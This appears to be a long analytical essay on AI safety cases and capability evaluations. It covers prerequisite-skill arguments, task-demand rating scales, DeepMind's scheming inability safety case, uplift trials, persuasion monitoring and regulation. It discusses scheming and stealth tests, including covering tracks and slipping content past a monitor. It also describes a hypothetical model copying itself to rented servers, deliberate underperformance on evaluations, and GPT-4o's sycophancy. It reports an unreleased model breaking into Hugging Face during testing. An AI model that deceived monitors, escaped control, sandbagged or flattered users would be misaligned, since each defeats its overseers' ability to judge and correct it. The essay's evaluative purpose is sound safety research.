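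None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers cryptanalysis. Anthropic's evaluations for the automated research threshold cover only AI research, though cryptanalysis seems to belong there too, since fast progress in it could threaten international security. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity concerns flaws in real systems and working attacks on them. An algorithm for an abstract lattice problem is neither, so a model could presumably discover one without reaching that threshold.

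The lattice result is not a counterexample to the strongest-domain argument. A counterexample would be a model that fell short in AI research but could cause severe harm through cryptanalysis, and this model didn't break any cryptographic standard. Anthropic had also declared the AI research threshold met 20 days before it published the papers. The publication date doesn't show when the model made the discovery, so we can't tell whether the discovery came before or after that declaration.

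The warning from AI research came 20 days before the news from cryptanalysis, which a defender of the argument could count as a success. But 20 days would be very little time to replace encryption used worldwide. The warning was also about the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic said it expected to double, so a cryptographer who read it would have had no particular reason to re-examine structured lattices.

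## Can one missing skill rule out several routes at once?

A threat route may need skills from several domains, so comparing whole domains can miss what would stop it. A developer can instead list the skills a route requires and look for one that the model lacks. One swimming test can show that someone couldn't swim out to a drowning person in a river, a lake or the sea. Similarly, one missing skill could make a model harmless in domains where nobody has tested it. But a non-swimmer could still throw a rope, and a model or its user may also find a way around the missing skill.

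### When a missing skill blocks a route

Suppose we can measure tasks and models on the same scale for each skill. Let *d* be the level of a skill that the route requires, *a* the model's level, and *h* the highest level a person or tool could supply in the model's place. The route is out of reach if both *a* and *h* are lower than *d* for at least one skill, however strong the model's other abilities are.

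A failed test can show that *a* is low. If the test demands level *t* and the model fails because it lacks this skill, then *a* < *t*. If an untested route demands at least as much, then *t* ≤ *d*, and so *a* < *d*. The failure therefore carries over to the untested route if four things are true:

1. The developer knows which missing skill caused the failure.
2. The untested route requires the same skill.
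3. It requires that skill at the level of the test or higher.
4. No person or tool can supply the skill instead.

A failed hacking test can count against a route in biology if both require the same skill. This argument doesn't depend on how closely abilities in the two domains are correlated. If any of the four conditions is false, though, the developer has only the weaker evidence from correlations.

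A missing skill rules out a route only if every way of carrying out that route requires the skill. Many routes can be carried out in more than one way, and an attacker will look for the easiest. For example, a model that can't crack a password may still get into an account by persuading the owner to reveal it.

A model that lacks a skill usually still succeeds occasionally. If it completes a step in 10% of attempts, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Repeated attempts help much less if the first failure alerts the target.

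### A model that loses track of its plan

A hypothetical model fails three ten-day tests: attacking a simulated network, running an online shop and completing a research project. The developer suspects it can't stick to a plan for that long. To check, the developer repeats the tests with a person who reviews the work each evening and restates the plan. The model now passes all three, so the missing skill was sticking to a plan.

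Suppose the model has a 70% chance of getting through any one day without losing track of its plan. Working alone, it has about a 3% chance of lasting ten days (0.7¹⁰). If a person notices each bad day and has the model repeat it, the model finishes in about 14 days on average (10 divided by 0.7), roughly four days longer than it would take with no bad days.

Three untested routes depend on this skill to very different degrees:

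| Untested route | Longest time the model must keep to a plan alone | Does the missing skill block the route? |
|---|---|---|
| The model copies itself to rented servers and earns the money to pay for them for a month | A month | Yes, unless software can keep the plan for it |
| A skilled engineer spends weeks sabotaging a factory and gives the model one step at a time | A few hours | No |
| The model writes a single message that persuades an official to make a disastrous decision | Minutes | No |

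The autonomous route is about as safe as this kind of argument can make it, because the model has roughly a one in 44,000 chance of keeping its plan for 30 days. But the developer must still show that better software, such as a program that stores the plan and checks progress against it, would not make up for this weakness.

The engineer supplies the planning, so the failed tests are no reason to think the sabotage would fail. The repeated tests are even slightly worrying, because they showed that the model does each day's work well when someone directs it. The persuasive message requires no long plan. Persuasion experiments have found that the ability to persuade depends heavily on choices made late in training, so the developer would learn little about it from tests of planning.

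The three failures have the same cause, so a new memory tool that fixed the planning problem would remove the developer's protection against every autonomous route at once.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

The example assumes that someone can measure abilities and demands on the same scale. Zhou and colleagues designed their 18 scales for this purpose. A language model follows written instructions for each scale to rate how much of each skill a question demands, from 0 to 5 or more. The levels rise steeply. At level 3, there should be a better than 95% chance that at least one person in a sample of 1,000 answers correctly.

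The method then estimates a model's ability on each scale from its answers to more than 16,000 questions. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the method, explains that the ability score is the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. A model with an ability of 3 could therefore still answer some questions at level 4, so a route that demands level 4 is not necessarily out of its reach.

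To predict results on new questions, the researchers train a statistical model on the ratings and on whether the AI model answered correctly. They score its predictions by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a random question the AI model got right than to a random one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, reports scores from 0.73 to 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks across 15 AI models.

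Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to come from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which is not the share of predictions that were right and was measured on new questions from *familiar* tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the AUROC was 0.851.

A threat route that nobody has tested is probably less like an unfamiliar task within a known benchmark than like an entirely new benchmark. Zhou and colleagues tested several versions of their predictor in both situations. These are the average AUROC scores:

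| Information the predictor used | New questions, familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the scales, with one predictor for all 15 models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 11 broader groups of scales | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful scales | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only how unusual, long and hard to guess the question was | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The predictions remain useful on unfamiliar benchmarks, but they are too inaccurate to rule anything out. They also got noticeably worse for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1. With the six most useful scales, its prediction score fell from 0.82 on familiar tasks to 0.74 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

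### Does one large shortfall mean failure?

Zhou and colleagues also tried a simple formula that, for each scale, turns the gap between ability *a* and demand *d* into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*^−(*a*−*d*)), which is 50% when the two are equal. It then combines the probabilities in a *generalised mean*, with a setting *r* that controls how much the lowest ones count. At *r* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *r* becomes very negative, only the lowest probability matters, which is what the prerequisite argument assumes.

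Imagine a model that exceeds a task's demands by two levels on 17 scales but falls four levels short on the last. Leaving out the formula's adjustment for lucky guesses, we get these predictions:

| How the formula combines the scales | Predicted chance of success | Average AUROC on real questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*r* = 1) | 83% | 0.741 |
| *r* = 0.25 | 77% | 0.757 |
| Geometric mean (*r* = 0) | 71% | 0.738 |
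| Lowest probability only | 2% | No figure |

The most accurate of the three settings tested gives this model a 77% chance of success, while treating the skills as strict prerequisites gives it 2%. Strength in some skills may make up for weakness in others on ordinary questions, or the ratings may overstate what a question requires.

The comparison doesn't refute the prerequisite argument. Zhou and colleagues write that a model will very probably fail if it is far below the demand on even one scale, and an average over 18 scales easily hides such a gap. They published no result for the lowest probability alone. But a high rating on a scale is not enough to show that a skill is indispensable, so a developer has to establish that separately for each route.

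### Could someone rate a route that nobody has built?

Ratings require only a description of a task, not the scores from other models that forecasts from correlations need. Specialists could list the steps of a known threat route and rate what each step demands of the model beyond what the attacker and available tools can do.

Evaluators can show that a route is out of reach by showing that the model can't meet the minimum for just one of the route's requirements. They could do the same for a whole class of routes. For example, every fully autonomous month-long operation requires the model and its software to keep a plan going for a month, whatever the other details are. This is one of the few ways to draw a conclusion about routes that no one has thought of, but it works only for routes in that class.

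The existing scales aren't ready for this use. Zhou and colleagues rated questions that a model answers by itself, whereas an attack can take many steps, during which attackers can recover from mistakes and defenders can respond. They leave adding "safety" demands to future work. If a route and a model both go beyond level 5, raters would need a longer scale to tell which is higher. The ratings would also be hard to check, because nobody could safely run the attack to see whether the predictions were right.

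The scale closest to the planning example is *Volume*, which rates how long a task would take a person. The ADeLe Team compares it with METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete. But a task can be long because it contains a hundred small, separate jobs that require patience but little planning. So a model's failure on long tasks would not by itself show which skill it lacked.

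*Nature* published the method in 2026, and the researchers have also made a shorter set of 6,179 questions. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that the scales date from March 2025 and that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. It has asked other researchers to help develop newer versions.

### DeepMind's argument from stealth and situational awareness

Google DeepMind used a prerequisite argument in a 2025 safety case about *scheming* for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm while working inside the company, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic *situational awareness*. Situational awareness means that the model knows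 facts about itself and its surroundings and can use them.

If a route requires both skills, lacking either one rules it out. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has enough stealth and a 20% chance that it has enough situational awareness. If these are independent, the chance that it has both is only 2%. But a model with both skills would also be unusually good at recognising the tests and hiding its abilities, so the chance could be as high as 10%.

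Six outside reviewers examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026). They praised it as unusually explicit, but disputed that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. They gave two historical counterexamples:

- On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems around the world. Estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more.
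- On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

According to Barrett and colleagues, the harm at both companies depended on access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary controls. The staff presumably knew where they worked and what their systems did, but nobody had to hide anything or use that knowledge to deceive.

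### How well does DeepMind's claim survive?

The best defence is that the Knight Capital loss and the CrowdStrike outage were accidents, while DeepMind was writing about scheming. Under Balesni and colleagues' definition, a model that can't hide its aims can't scheme. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike outage meets their definition.

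A defender could add that accidents are a poor guide to what a saboteur can do. Engineers change software so often that occasionally a change is disastrous by chance. A saboteur has to create such a change on purpose and get it past reviewers, which normally takes some concealment.

Balesni and colleagues distinguish two claims that help to settle the dispute. *Scheming inability* means that a model can't scheme. *Harm inability* means that it couldn't cause an unacceptable outcome even if it tried and nobody restrained it. They calculate the risk from scheming by multiplying the probabilities that the model can scheme, that it will if it can, and that this leads to an unacceptable outcome. If the model lacks a prerequisite for scheming, the first probability is close to zero, and so is the product. This doesn't reduce the risk from accidents or human misuse, which the calculation doesn't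 cover.

The defence therefore works if DeepMind claimed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind mostly makes this narrower claim in the text of the safety case, but the main diagram contains the broader claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned." Barrett and colleagues understood that DeepMind had chosen the broader wording on purpose, because it assumed ordinary oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. The CrowdStrike outage is strong evidence against that assumption.

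Even the narrower claim depends on how much stealth a saboteur needs. DeepMind reasoned that companies' oversight of their staff has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging them. Barrett and colleagues call this an intuitive analogy rather than evidence, and point out that AI systems can work faster and produce more than people can review. A model that is only moderately good at making a harmful change look routine would fail a test of exceptional stealth but might still get one bad change approved.

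The deployment may also supply what the model lacks. A model doesn't have to work out where it is running if its instructions, memory or logs contain that information. Software that divides a job into many innocent-looking steps can provide some of the concealment. DeepMind mostly tested the model without this kind of help. In the notation used earlier, its tests measured *a*, but the argument also depends on *h* being low.

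Barrett and colleagues describe a scenario in which an engineer gives a coding agent wide access to a live system. The agent changes some settings and submits the changes with a plausible summary. A reviewer approves the changes, and under ordinary traffic they cause a chain of failures that cuts off airlines and hospitals. Barrett and colleagues list stealth and situational awareness as helpful for this route, but not necessary.

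The cause of the test failures is also uncertain. In nine of the 11 situational awareness tests, the model had to realise that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file. A model that understands its situation could still fail these tests because it gives up easily or uses tools badly. One of the five stealth tests also required long-term strategy, so a model could fail it because of poor planning rather than poor concealment.

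The reviewers considered two other stealth tests more informative. One required the model to cover its tracks through several steps, and the other required it to get forbidden content past a monitor. Overall, they judged the tests moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the specific skills tested, but weak evidence that it lacked the stealth or awareness that would matter in real use. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and had set out to show that the system was unsafe, so they may have missed evidence in its favour. Their objections about why the model failed are still convincing, because the published tests are enough to support them.

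DeepMind limited the safety case to the model's immediate successors over the following four months, so it expired long ago. Developers also have good commercial reasons to supply the missing skills, since an agent is more useful to customers if it understands its situation or can keep a plan going for days. When a safety argument relies on a model lacking a skill that customers want, the developer is usually working to add that skill, which would make the argument obsolete.

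### Harms that need hardly any skill

No missing skill can block a route that requires only a little of each skill. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had not tracked sycophancy in its deployment tests.

Flattery takes no special ability, and the previous version could also have flattered anyone who asked it to. The update changed how often the model flattered people without being asked, which is a change in its *propensity*, or tendency, rather than its capability. Both versions would probably have scored about the same on a test of maximum capability, and better elicitation would not have revealed the difference.

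The episode fell far short of severe harm as developers define it, but rare bad outcomes can add up when millions of people use a model. If one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, testers who try 1,000 conversations have a 99% chance of seeing no such case. At the same rate, 100 million real conversations would include about 1,000 cases.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) explains why tendencies need a different kind of measurement from capabilities. More of a capability makes success on a task more likely, or at least no less likely, whereas either too much or too little of a tendency can cause failure. In one example, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth the most on average, at $15. An overly cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500.

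In this approach, the chance of success is the product of two S-shaped curves. One rises as the tendency passes a lower limit, and the other falls as it passes an upper limit, so the product peaks between the two limits. If the upper limit is moved to infinity, only the rising curve remains, which is the usual formula for a capability. For sycophancy, the peak would lie between a model that agrees with everything and one that disagrees even when the user is right.

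The prerequisite argument depends on a model's chance of passing a test rising with the trait being tested. A model that fails a capability test probably has too little ability, so the developer can conclude that it would also fail at anything harder. Tests of tendencies are different because a model that fails one could have too weak or too strong a tendency, and there may be no harder task to which the result applies.

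Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four tendencies, including attitudes to risk and a readiness to answer questions the model knows nothing about. They pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other and measured how far each tendency moved. Their estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone. Sycophancy was not one of the four, so the study doesn't show how well the method would have worked on GPT-4o.

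A reassuring tendency, such as a model's reluctance to cause harm, also protects mainly against harm that nobody intends. The engineer in the factory example already wants to cause damage and may be able to overcome that reluctance through instructions or further training.

Some harms could become more likely as a model gets more reliable. Barrett and colleagues describe a company whose engineers start by giving a model small jobs, see that it does them well, and gradually hand over most of their work. Eventually nobody understands the software well enough to notice or correct a serious fault. The model has to be able to work by itself, but it doesn't need stealth, situational awareness or a misaligned goal.

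## When does a route need a measure of its own?

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) decided that a dangerous result in any one category would trigger its safety rules, even if the model was weak in all the others. It reasoned that abilities in different domains may not improve at the same rate. If so, a reassuring result in one category is weak evidence that the model is safe in another. But no developer can test every threat route separately, so it helps to know when evidence from another domain is good enough and when a route needs a *route-specific measure*. This is a test, trial or monitoring scheme designed from the steps of that route.

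Borrowed evidence works best for models well behind the frontier. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on its members' practices, describes *relative capability assessments*, in which a developer compares a new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. The developer picks benchmarks that correlate with many other abilities, to avoid testing every high-risk area exhaustively. If the new model scores lower on all of them, the developer can usually stop testing. The report makes an exception for qualitatively new abilities, such as operating a computer, which specialists have to assess for added risk even if the model scores lower on the usual benchmarks.

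### Where evidence from other domains runs out

A route most clearly needs its own measure when it depends on a skill that no tested domain uses. OpenAI uses biology tests to assess chemical weapons, and the two share some laboratory work. But finding a mathematical attack on an encryption method, as Anthropic's model did with lattices, takes neither laboratory knowledge nor practice at breaking into networks. A developer who had tested only those two skills would have had almost no evidence about whether its model could find such an attack.

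A route may also need so little skill that a model can fail a hard test and still help an attacker. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI noted that tasks other than programming, such as translation, are a sizable bottleneck for hackers. A gang that writes poor English needs only a fluent model to send convincing messages to its victims. Any current chatbot is fluent, so one that fails to break into a simulated network could still help this gang. If nobody knows how much capability a route requires, the developer has to allow for it requiring this little.

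Other routes depend on what happens away from the computer. A novice who wants to grow cells has to keep them free of contamination for days. The novice may carry out a model's perfect instructions badly, or make up for vague ones by watching a video. A written quiz measures only the model's contribution. Persuasion raises the same problem, because the outcome depends on how people react.

Secrecy is a different difficulty, because it keeps outside testers from building a measure at all. OpenAI writes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context." Outsiders can ask a model about published physics, but they don't know how close its answers come to solving the steps that hold back real weapons programmes. Even if they guessed the right question, they couldn't grade the answer. Only a government laboratory, or a company working with one, could build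 a proper test.

OpenAI checks whether its models refuse dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, but refusals don't show what a model knows. If a model failed public nuclear questions, that would be somewhat reassuring, because it would probably struggle with the classified steps too. Current models can presumably answer the public questions well, though, and outsiders can't infer from that whether the models could handle the classified steps.

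### Building a test from the steps of an attack

Researchers have described how to build such a measure in the most detail for cyber operations. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to raise cyber risk unacceptably. The developer starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evaluators to check. The developer also lists *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might be false even though the evidence seems to support it.

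The template starts with a *risk model*, which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a person without technical expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI model would not raise this person to the next tier of attacker, a cybersecurity apprentice.

| Step | In the worked example | What could go wrong |
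|---|---|---|
| Risk model | A non-expert attacks critical infrastructure | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| Proxy tasks | Exercises in finding flaws and in exploiting them | Evaluators have an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly |
| Score thresholds | What non-experts and apprentices achieve with an internet search | Volunteers may be less determined than real attackers |
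| Evaluation setting | The model works by itself with some human oversight | Attackers may have better training data or tools |
| Result | The model scores below apprentice level | The model underperforms on purpose, or the test contains errors |

The proxy tasks are *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. They are easy to grade because the player either finds the string or doesn't.

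The evaluation setting can change whether a model looks safe. Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the exercises with an internet search and apprentices solve 40%. Non-experts who chat with the model solve 25%, which looks safe because it is below the apprentices' score. But the model solves 45% on its own inside a well-designed agent. A non-expert who obtained that agent could let it do the work and get better results than an apprentice. Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to choose settings that suit the risk model and to justify the choice with expert advice.

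They also note that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggest that developers attach probabilities instead. If a developer were 90% sure of each of four independent claims (the right risk models, suitable tasks, thorough elicitation and accurate results), it could be only 66% sure of all four. The other 34% is the chance that at least one claim is wrong, not the chance of an attack, because the model might still be harmless even if a claim is wrong.

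Even a template this specific relies on untested routes resembling tested ones. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated abilities. If the model can't help with these, they write, "it is unlikely that there is another area of high concern." This reasoning is sound if experts correctly identify the easiest routes for an attacker with an AI model, but they may instead identify the routes that are easiest for people. In the biology tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model did better on the questions that human experts found harder.

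The template deals with unfamiliar attacks by dividing all cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, which leaves no logical gap. But developers can test only for the conventional attacks. For novel ones, they have to show that they are watching for new methods, will revise the safety case if one appears, and can take the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters for this argument. Harm may spread faster than anyone can respond, especially if people have downloaded the model, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

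The cyber inability argument no longer works for the strongest models, now that Astra has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. The template is still useful for weaker models, and tests built from the steps of an attack can show a developer when its argument has stopped working.

### Trials that put people in the test

For routes that involve human attackers, the most direct measure is an *uplift trial*. Researchers give one group access to a model, withhold it from another, and measure the uplift, which is the difference in how well the two groups do.

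The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two kinds of assessment. A *bottleneck assessment* tests one ability that experts think is holding attackers back, such as laboratory skill. A *threat simulation* has people carry out a long sequence of steps from a harmless version of the whole scenario. The simulation is more expensive, but it doesn't depend on the experts having picked the right bottleneck. The Forum suggests using it when a model has removed all the bottlenecks anyone can identify.

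*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that came close to simulating a threat. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either language models or only the internet. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from genetic material.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
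|---|---|---|
| Completed the workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could have cut the novices' chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

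The result for the full workflow is even less certain, because only about nine people completed it. By a standard calculation, a trial would need around 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. A developer who reported "no significant uplift" from this trial would be correct, but could not conclude that the models gave no dangerous help.

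The trial still supports using separate measures. Language models already did well on written biology tests in 2025, and those scores might have led someone to expect a much larger effect in the laboratory than the trial found. The written tests would have overstated the danger in this case, but they could understate it for another route.

Such trials also go out of date quickly. By the time the results appeared in 2026, developers had released stronger models. Anthropic's November 2026 exercise with Mythos 5.2 used a current model, but relied on graders' estimates of how long the work would have taken without it. A developer may have to choose between a rigorous trial of an old model and a less rigorous trial of the model it wants to release. Running the trial on an old model and adding bottleneck tests of the new one would be a reasonable compromise, if the developer accounts for the improvement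 between the two models.

### Should developers test for manipulation or watch for it?

OpenAI used to measure persuasion as one of its four main risk categories. Its 2023 scale compared a model's writing with human persuaders:

- *Low:* about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- *Medium:* comparable to an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with an ordinary person.
- *High:* comparable to someone who can change opinion across a whole country.
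- *Critical:* able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

OpenAI stopped evaluating persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, when recent models had already reached Medium risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The company argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm.

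OpenAI (2026) put manipulation back on a list in May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework, but the company still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

An influence operation depends on its accounts, its audience and its timing, none of which a laboratory test reproduces. A very persuasive model does little damage if nobody reads its output, and a large, patient organisation could do a lot of damage with a mediocre one. Investigators can look for such organisations in the AI company's records, for example by checking whether one customer has requested thousands of posts in the voices of different people.

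Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, gives the main objection. OpenAI's criteria exclude harm that people could still remedy after it begins. But people a model has persuaded may no longer want to remedy it, and sufficiently strong persuasion could convince them that the model isn't dangerous. Mowshowitz thinks this problem starts well below the old Critical level. He also argues that a preparedness framework should track risks long before they become serious, which a company can't do if it waits for evidence of misuse.

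Monitoring also has practical limits. OpenAI can monitor how people use its own services, but not how they use a model whose weights they have downloaded. Investigators who look for customers breaking the rules may also miss a model that nudges millions of ordinary users in one direction, because no single conversation would look suspicious.

A test before release would require fairly few resources. Hackenburg and colleagues found a gap of 3.5 points out of 100 between two versions of GPT-4o. Assuming participants' final opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, 800 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. At nine minutes per conversation, testing both versions would take about 240 hours of conversation. The test would show whether a new version was unusually persuasive before millions of people used it, though it wouldn't predict the outcome of a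 real campaign.

OpenAI's argument therefore supports monitoring more than it supports skipping tests. Monitoring can find the people who misuse a model, but a company can't use it before release to judge whether to worry more about this version than about the last.

### Searching for routes that nobody has named

All these measures start from a route that somebody has described. Nobody can design a test for a route that nobody has named, but developers can look for unnamed routes and then build a measure for any they find.

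One way is to have an AI model do the searching. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) gives one model the role of scientist and another the role of subject, though the same model can play both. The scientist model generates a task, with instructions and a way to score the answer, and the subject model attempts it. The scientist model then uses the earlier tasks and results to propose a new task, and the cycle repeats.

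Lu, Hu and Clune used the method on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. It produced thousands of distinct tasks, which they grouped into dozens of broader areas of ability and failure. They also asked people to judge the results, and those judgments agreed closely with the automatic scores.

The search doesn't begin with a list of hazards, so it could find a strength that no hazard specialist had thought to test. Suppose it showed that a model was surprisingly good at inferring a building's layout from photographs of its outside. That ability is not yet a threat route, because it has no attacker, steps or target. A security specialist would have to work out who could use it and for what, and then design a test for that use.

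A search of this kind would miss several types of route:

- *Tasks the scientist model can't imagine.* If one model plays both roles, or both models learned from similar data, they may share blind spots.
- *Tasks it can't grade.* A subject model that made a real discovery might get a low score because the scientist model didn't recognise it.
- *Tasks that need time, people or equipment.* A short written exercise can't show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory or whether a crowd would believe a rumour.
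- *Tasks it won't propose.* A scientist model that refuses to discuss dangerous subjects will steer the search away from them.

Developers could reduce the first problem by using scientist models from different companies, and they could reduce the last by using versions without the usual refusals. The grading problem will probably get worse as models improve, because there is no stronger model to examine the strongest one.

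Human specialists can cover some of what the automated search misses. In *exploratory red-teaming*, a developer asks them to find harms that are not on its list, instead of checking for the listed ones. Companies' published plans include this less often than readers might expect. OpenAI's "deep dives" include red-teaming by human experts, but OpenAI describes the purpose of the deep dives as checking whether a model has crossed a known threshold. For an exploratory exercise, it would make sense to recruit people from outside the usual fields, such as fraud investigators or power grid engineers, since they know about weaknesses that biologists and hackers may never have considered.

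The last chance to find an untested route is when something goes wrong. OpenAI collects reports of possible incidents from automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press. This can fail, as it did in 2026, when one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

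Monitoring can't be relied on to catch unnamed routes if a company monitors only the models it considers capable enough to be dangerous. If the company wrongly concludes that a model is incapable, it won't monitor that model, so it will have neither a test for the route nor a way to notice when the model uses it.

OpenAI responded by requiring new monitoring for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as its Sol model. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model processes, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. They add about 20% to the computing cost, which helps explain why a company might want to exempt weaker models.

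An alert after 30 minutes is quick enough to interrupt an operation that takes days, but some disasters happen faster. Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, so the alert would have come two-thirds of the way through. The classifiers also have to flag the activity as concerning. They are more likely to flag an unfamiliar route if it includes a familiar step, such as breaking into a computer, than if each step looks like ordinary work.

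### What laws and company policies require

The European Union's Code of Practice has the most explicit duty to look beyond a fixed list of risks. Developers who sign it must assess the four systemic risks it names and follow a structured process to identify others. They have to consider what the model can do, what has happened with similar models, and any serious incidents. Their evaluations should also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and abilities.

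The duty doesn't guarantee that a developer will find anything. OpenAI's framework describes a broad process for identifying risks that draws on the company's own research, academics, independent specialists, other companies and governments. OpenAI arrives at the same four categories that the code already names. Those may be the only ones that qualify, but a reader can't tell because the framework doesn't list the candidates OpenAI rejected.

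The code has lighter requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risk the developer has already found acceptable. For example, the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks than the older one, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The developer must also know of no other difference likely to increase the risk.

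This is a legal version of the relative capability assessment, with the sensible restriction that the developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. A low biology score therefore does not excuse a model from manipulation tests. But an unnamed route has no relevant benchmark, so the protection depends on what the developer can foresee. A small model trained specifically to negotiate might pass every benchmark comparison, and its developer would then have to recognise without outside help that the training had opened a new route.

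California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is narrower. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed kinds of conduct: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

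That definition excludes other kinds of harm, however many people they kill. It wouldn't cover, for example, a campaign that used a model to talk thousands of patients out of taking their medicine. A closed list makes the law easier to enforce, since developers can know in advance what they have to assess. But the law then puts no pressure on them to search for hazards outside the list.

Anthropic's policy is voluntary, but it goes further in one respect. Version 3.4 requires each of the company's risk reports to state the criteria used to decide which threat models to assess. This helps readers judge untested routes because they can see why a hazard is missing. If Anthropic left out a hazard because it judged that a model couldn't cause enough damage that way, better threshold estimates could show whether that was right. An omission made because the hazard was hard to measure would provide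 no reassurance.

Anthropic also plans for outside reviewers to examine some of these reports. It asks them whether a report contains enough information to assess the "identified risks", how rigorous the report's reasoning is, and whether they disagree with any key claim. It doesn't directly ask them what is missing from the list of threats. A reviewer could still point out a missing threat by disputing Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient, but it would be better for Anthropic to ask about missing threats directly.

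### Should "unknown unknowns" have a place in a safety framework?

OpenAI acknowledged this gap in its 2023 framework, writing that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and making "seeking out unknown-unknowns" one of the framework's five main elements. Its Preparedness team had to watch for new kinds of risk and argue for adding them. The team reported to the company's leaders every month and could request a faster decision if a severe risk developed suddenly.

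In the same document, OpenAI said it had tried to find the smallest set of "tripwires" needed for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. If it succeeded, every such catastrophe would require a dangerous level of ability in cyber operations, weapons, persuasion or autonomy, and a model weak in all four could be presumed safe. The search for unknown risks was a check on whether any catastrophe fell outside those four categories.

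The 2025 version removed this search as a separate element. OpenAI now reviews its tracked categories periodically, or when it learns something significant. It also stopped tracking persuasion, one of the four original tripwires. Failures in the categories it still tracks therefore support a weaker conclusion than failures in all four would have.

The change is defensible because nobody can set a capability threshold for an unknown danger or design a test for it that a model could fail. A company could promise for years to look for such dangers while doing little, and outsiders would struggle to tell. Limiting the framework to risks with an identifiable cause and a workable measure makes its promises easier to check, and OpenAI can still add a risk once someone describes it.

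Mowshowitz rejects this reasoning. He argues that revising a framework after a danger becomes known is completely different from treating unknown dangers as a threat in advance. He rated GPT-4 Turbo on a scale where 1 was Low and 4 was Critical, and gave unknown unknowns 2.2, slightly more than any named category.

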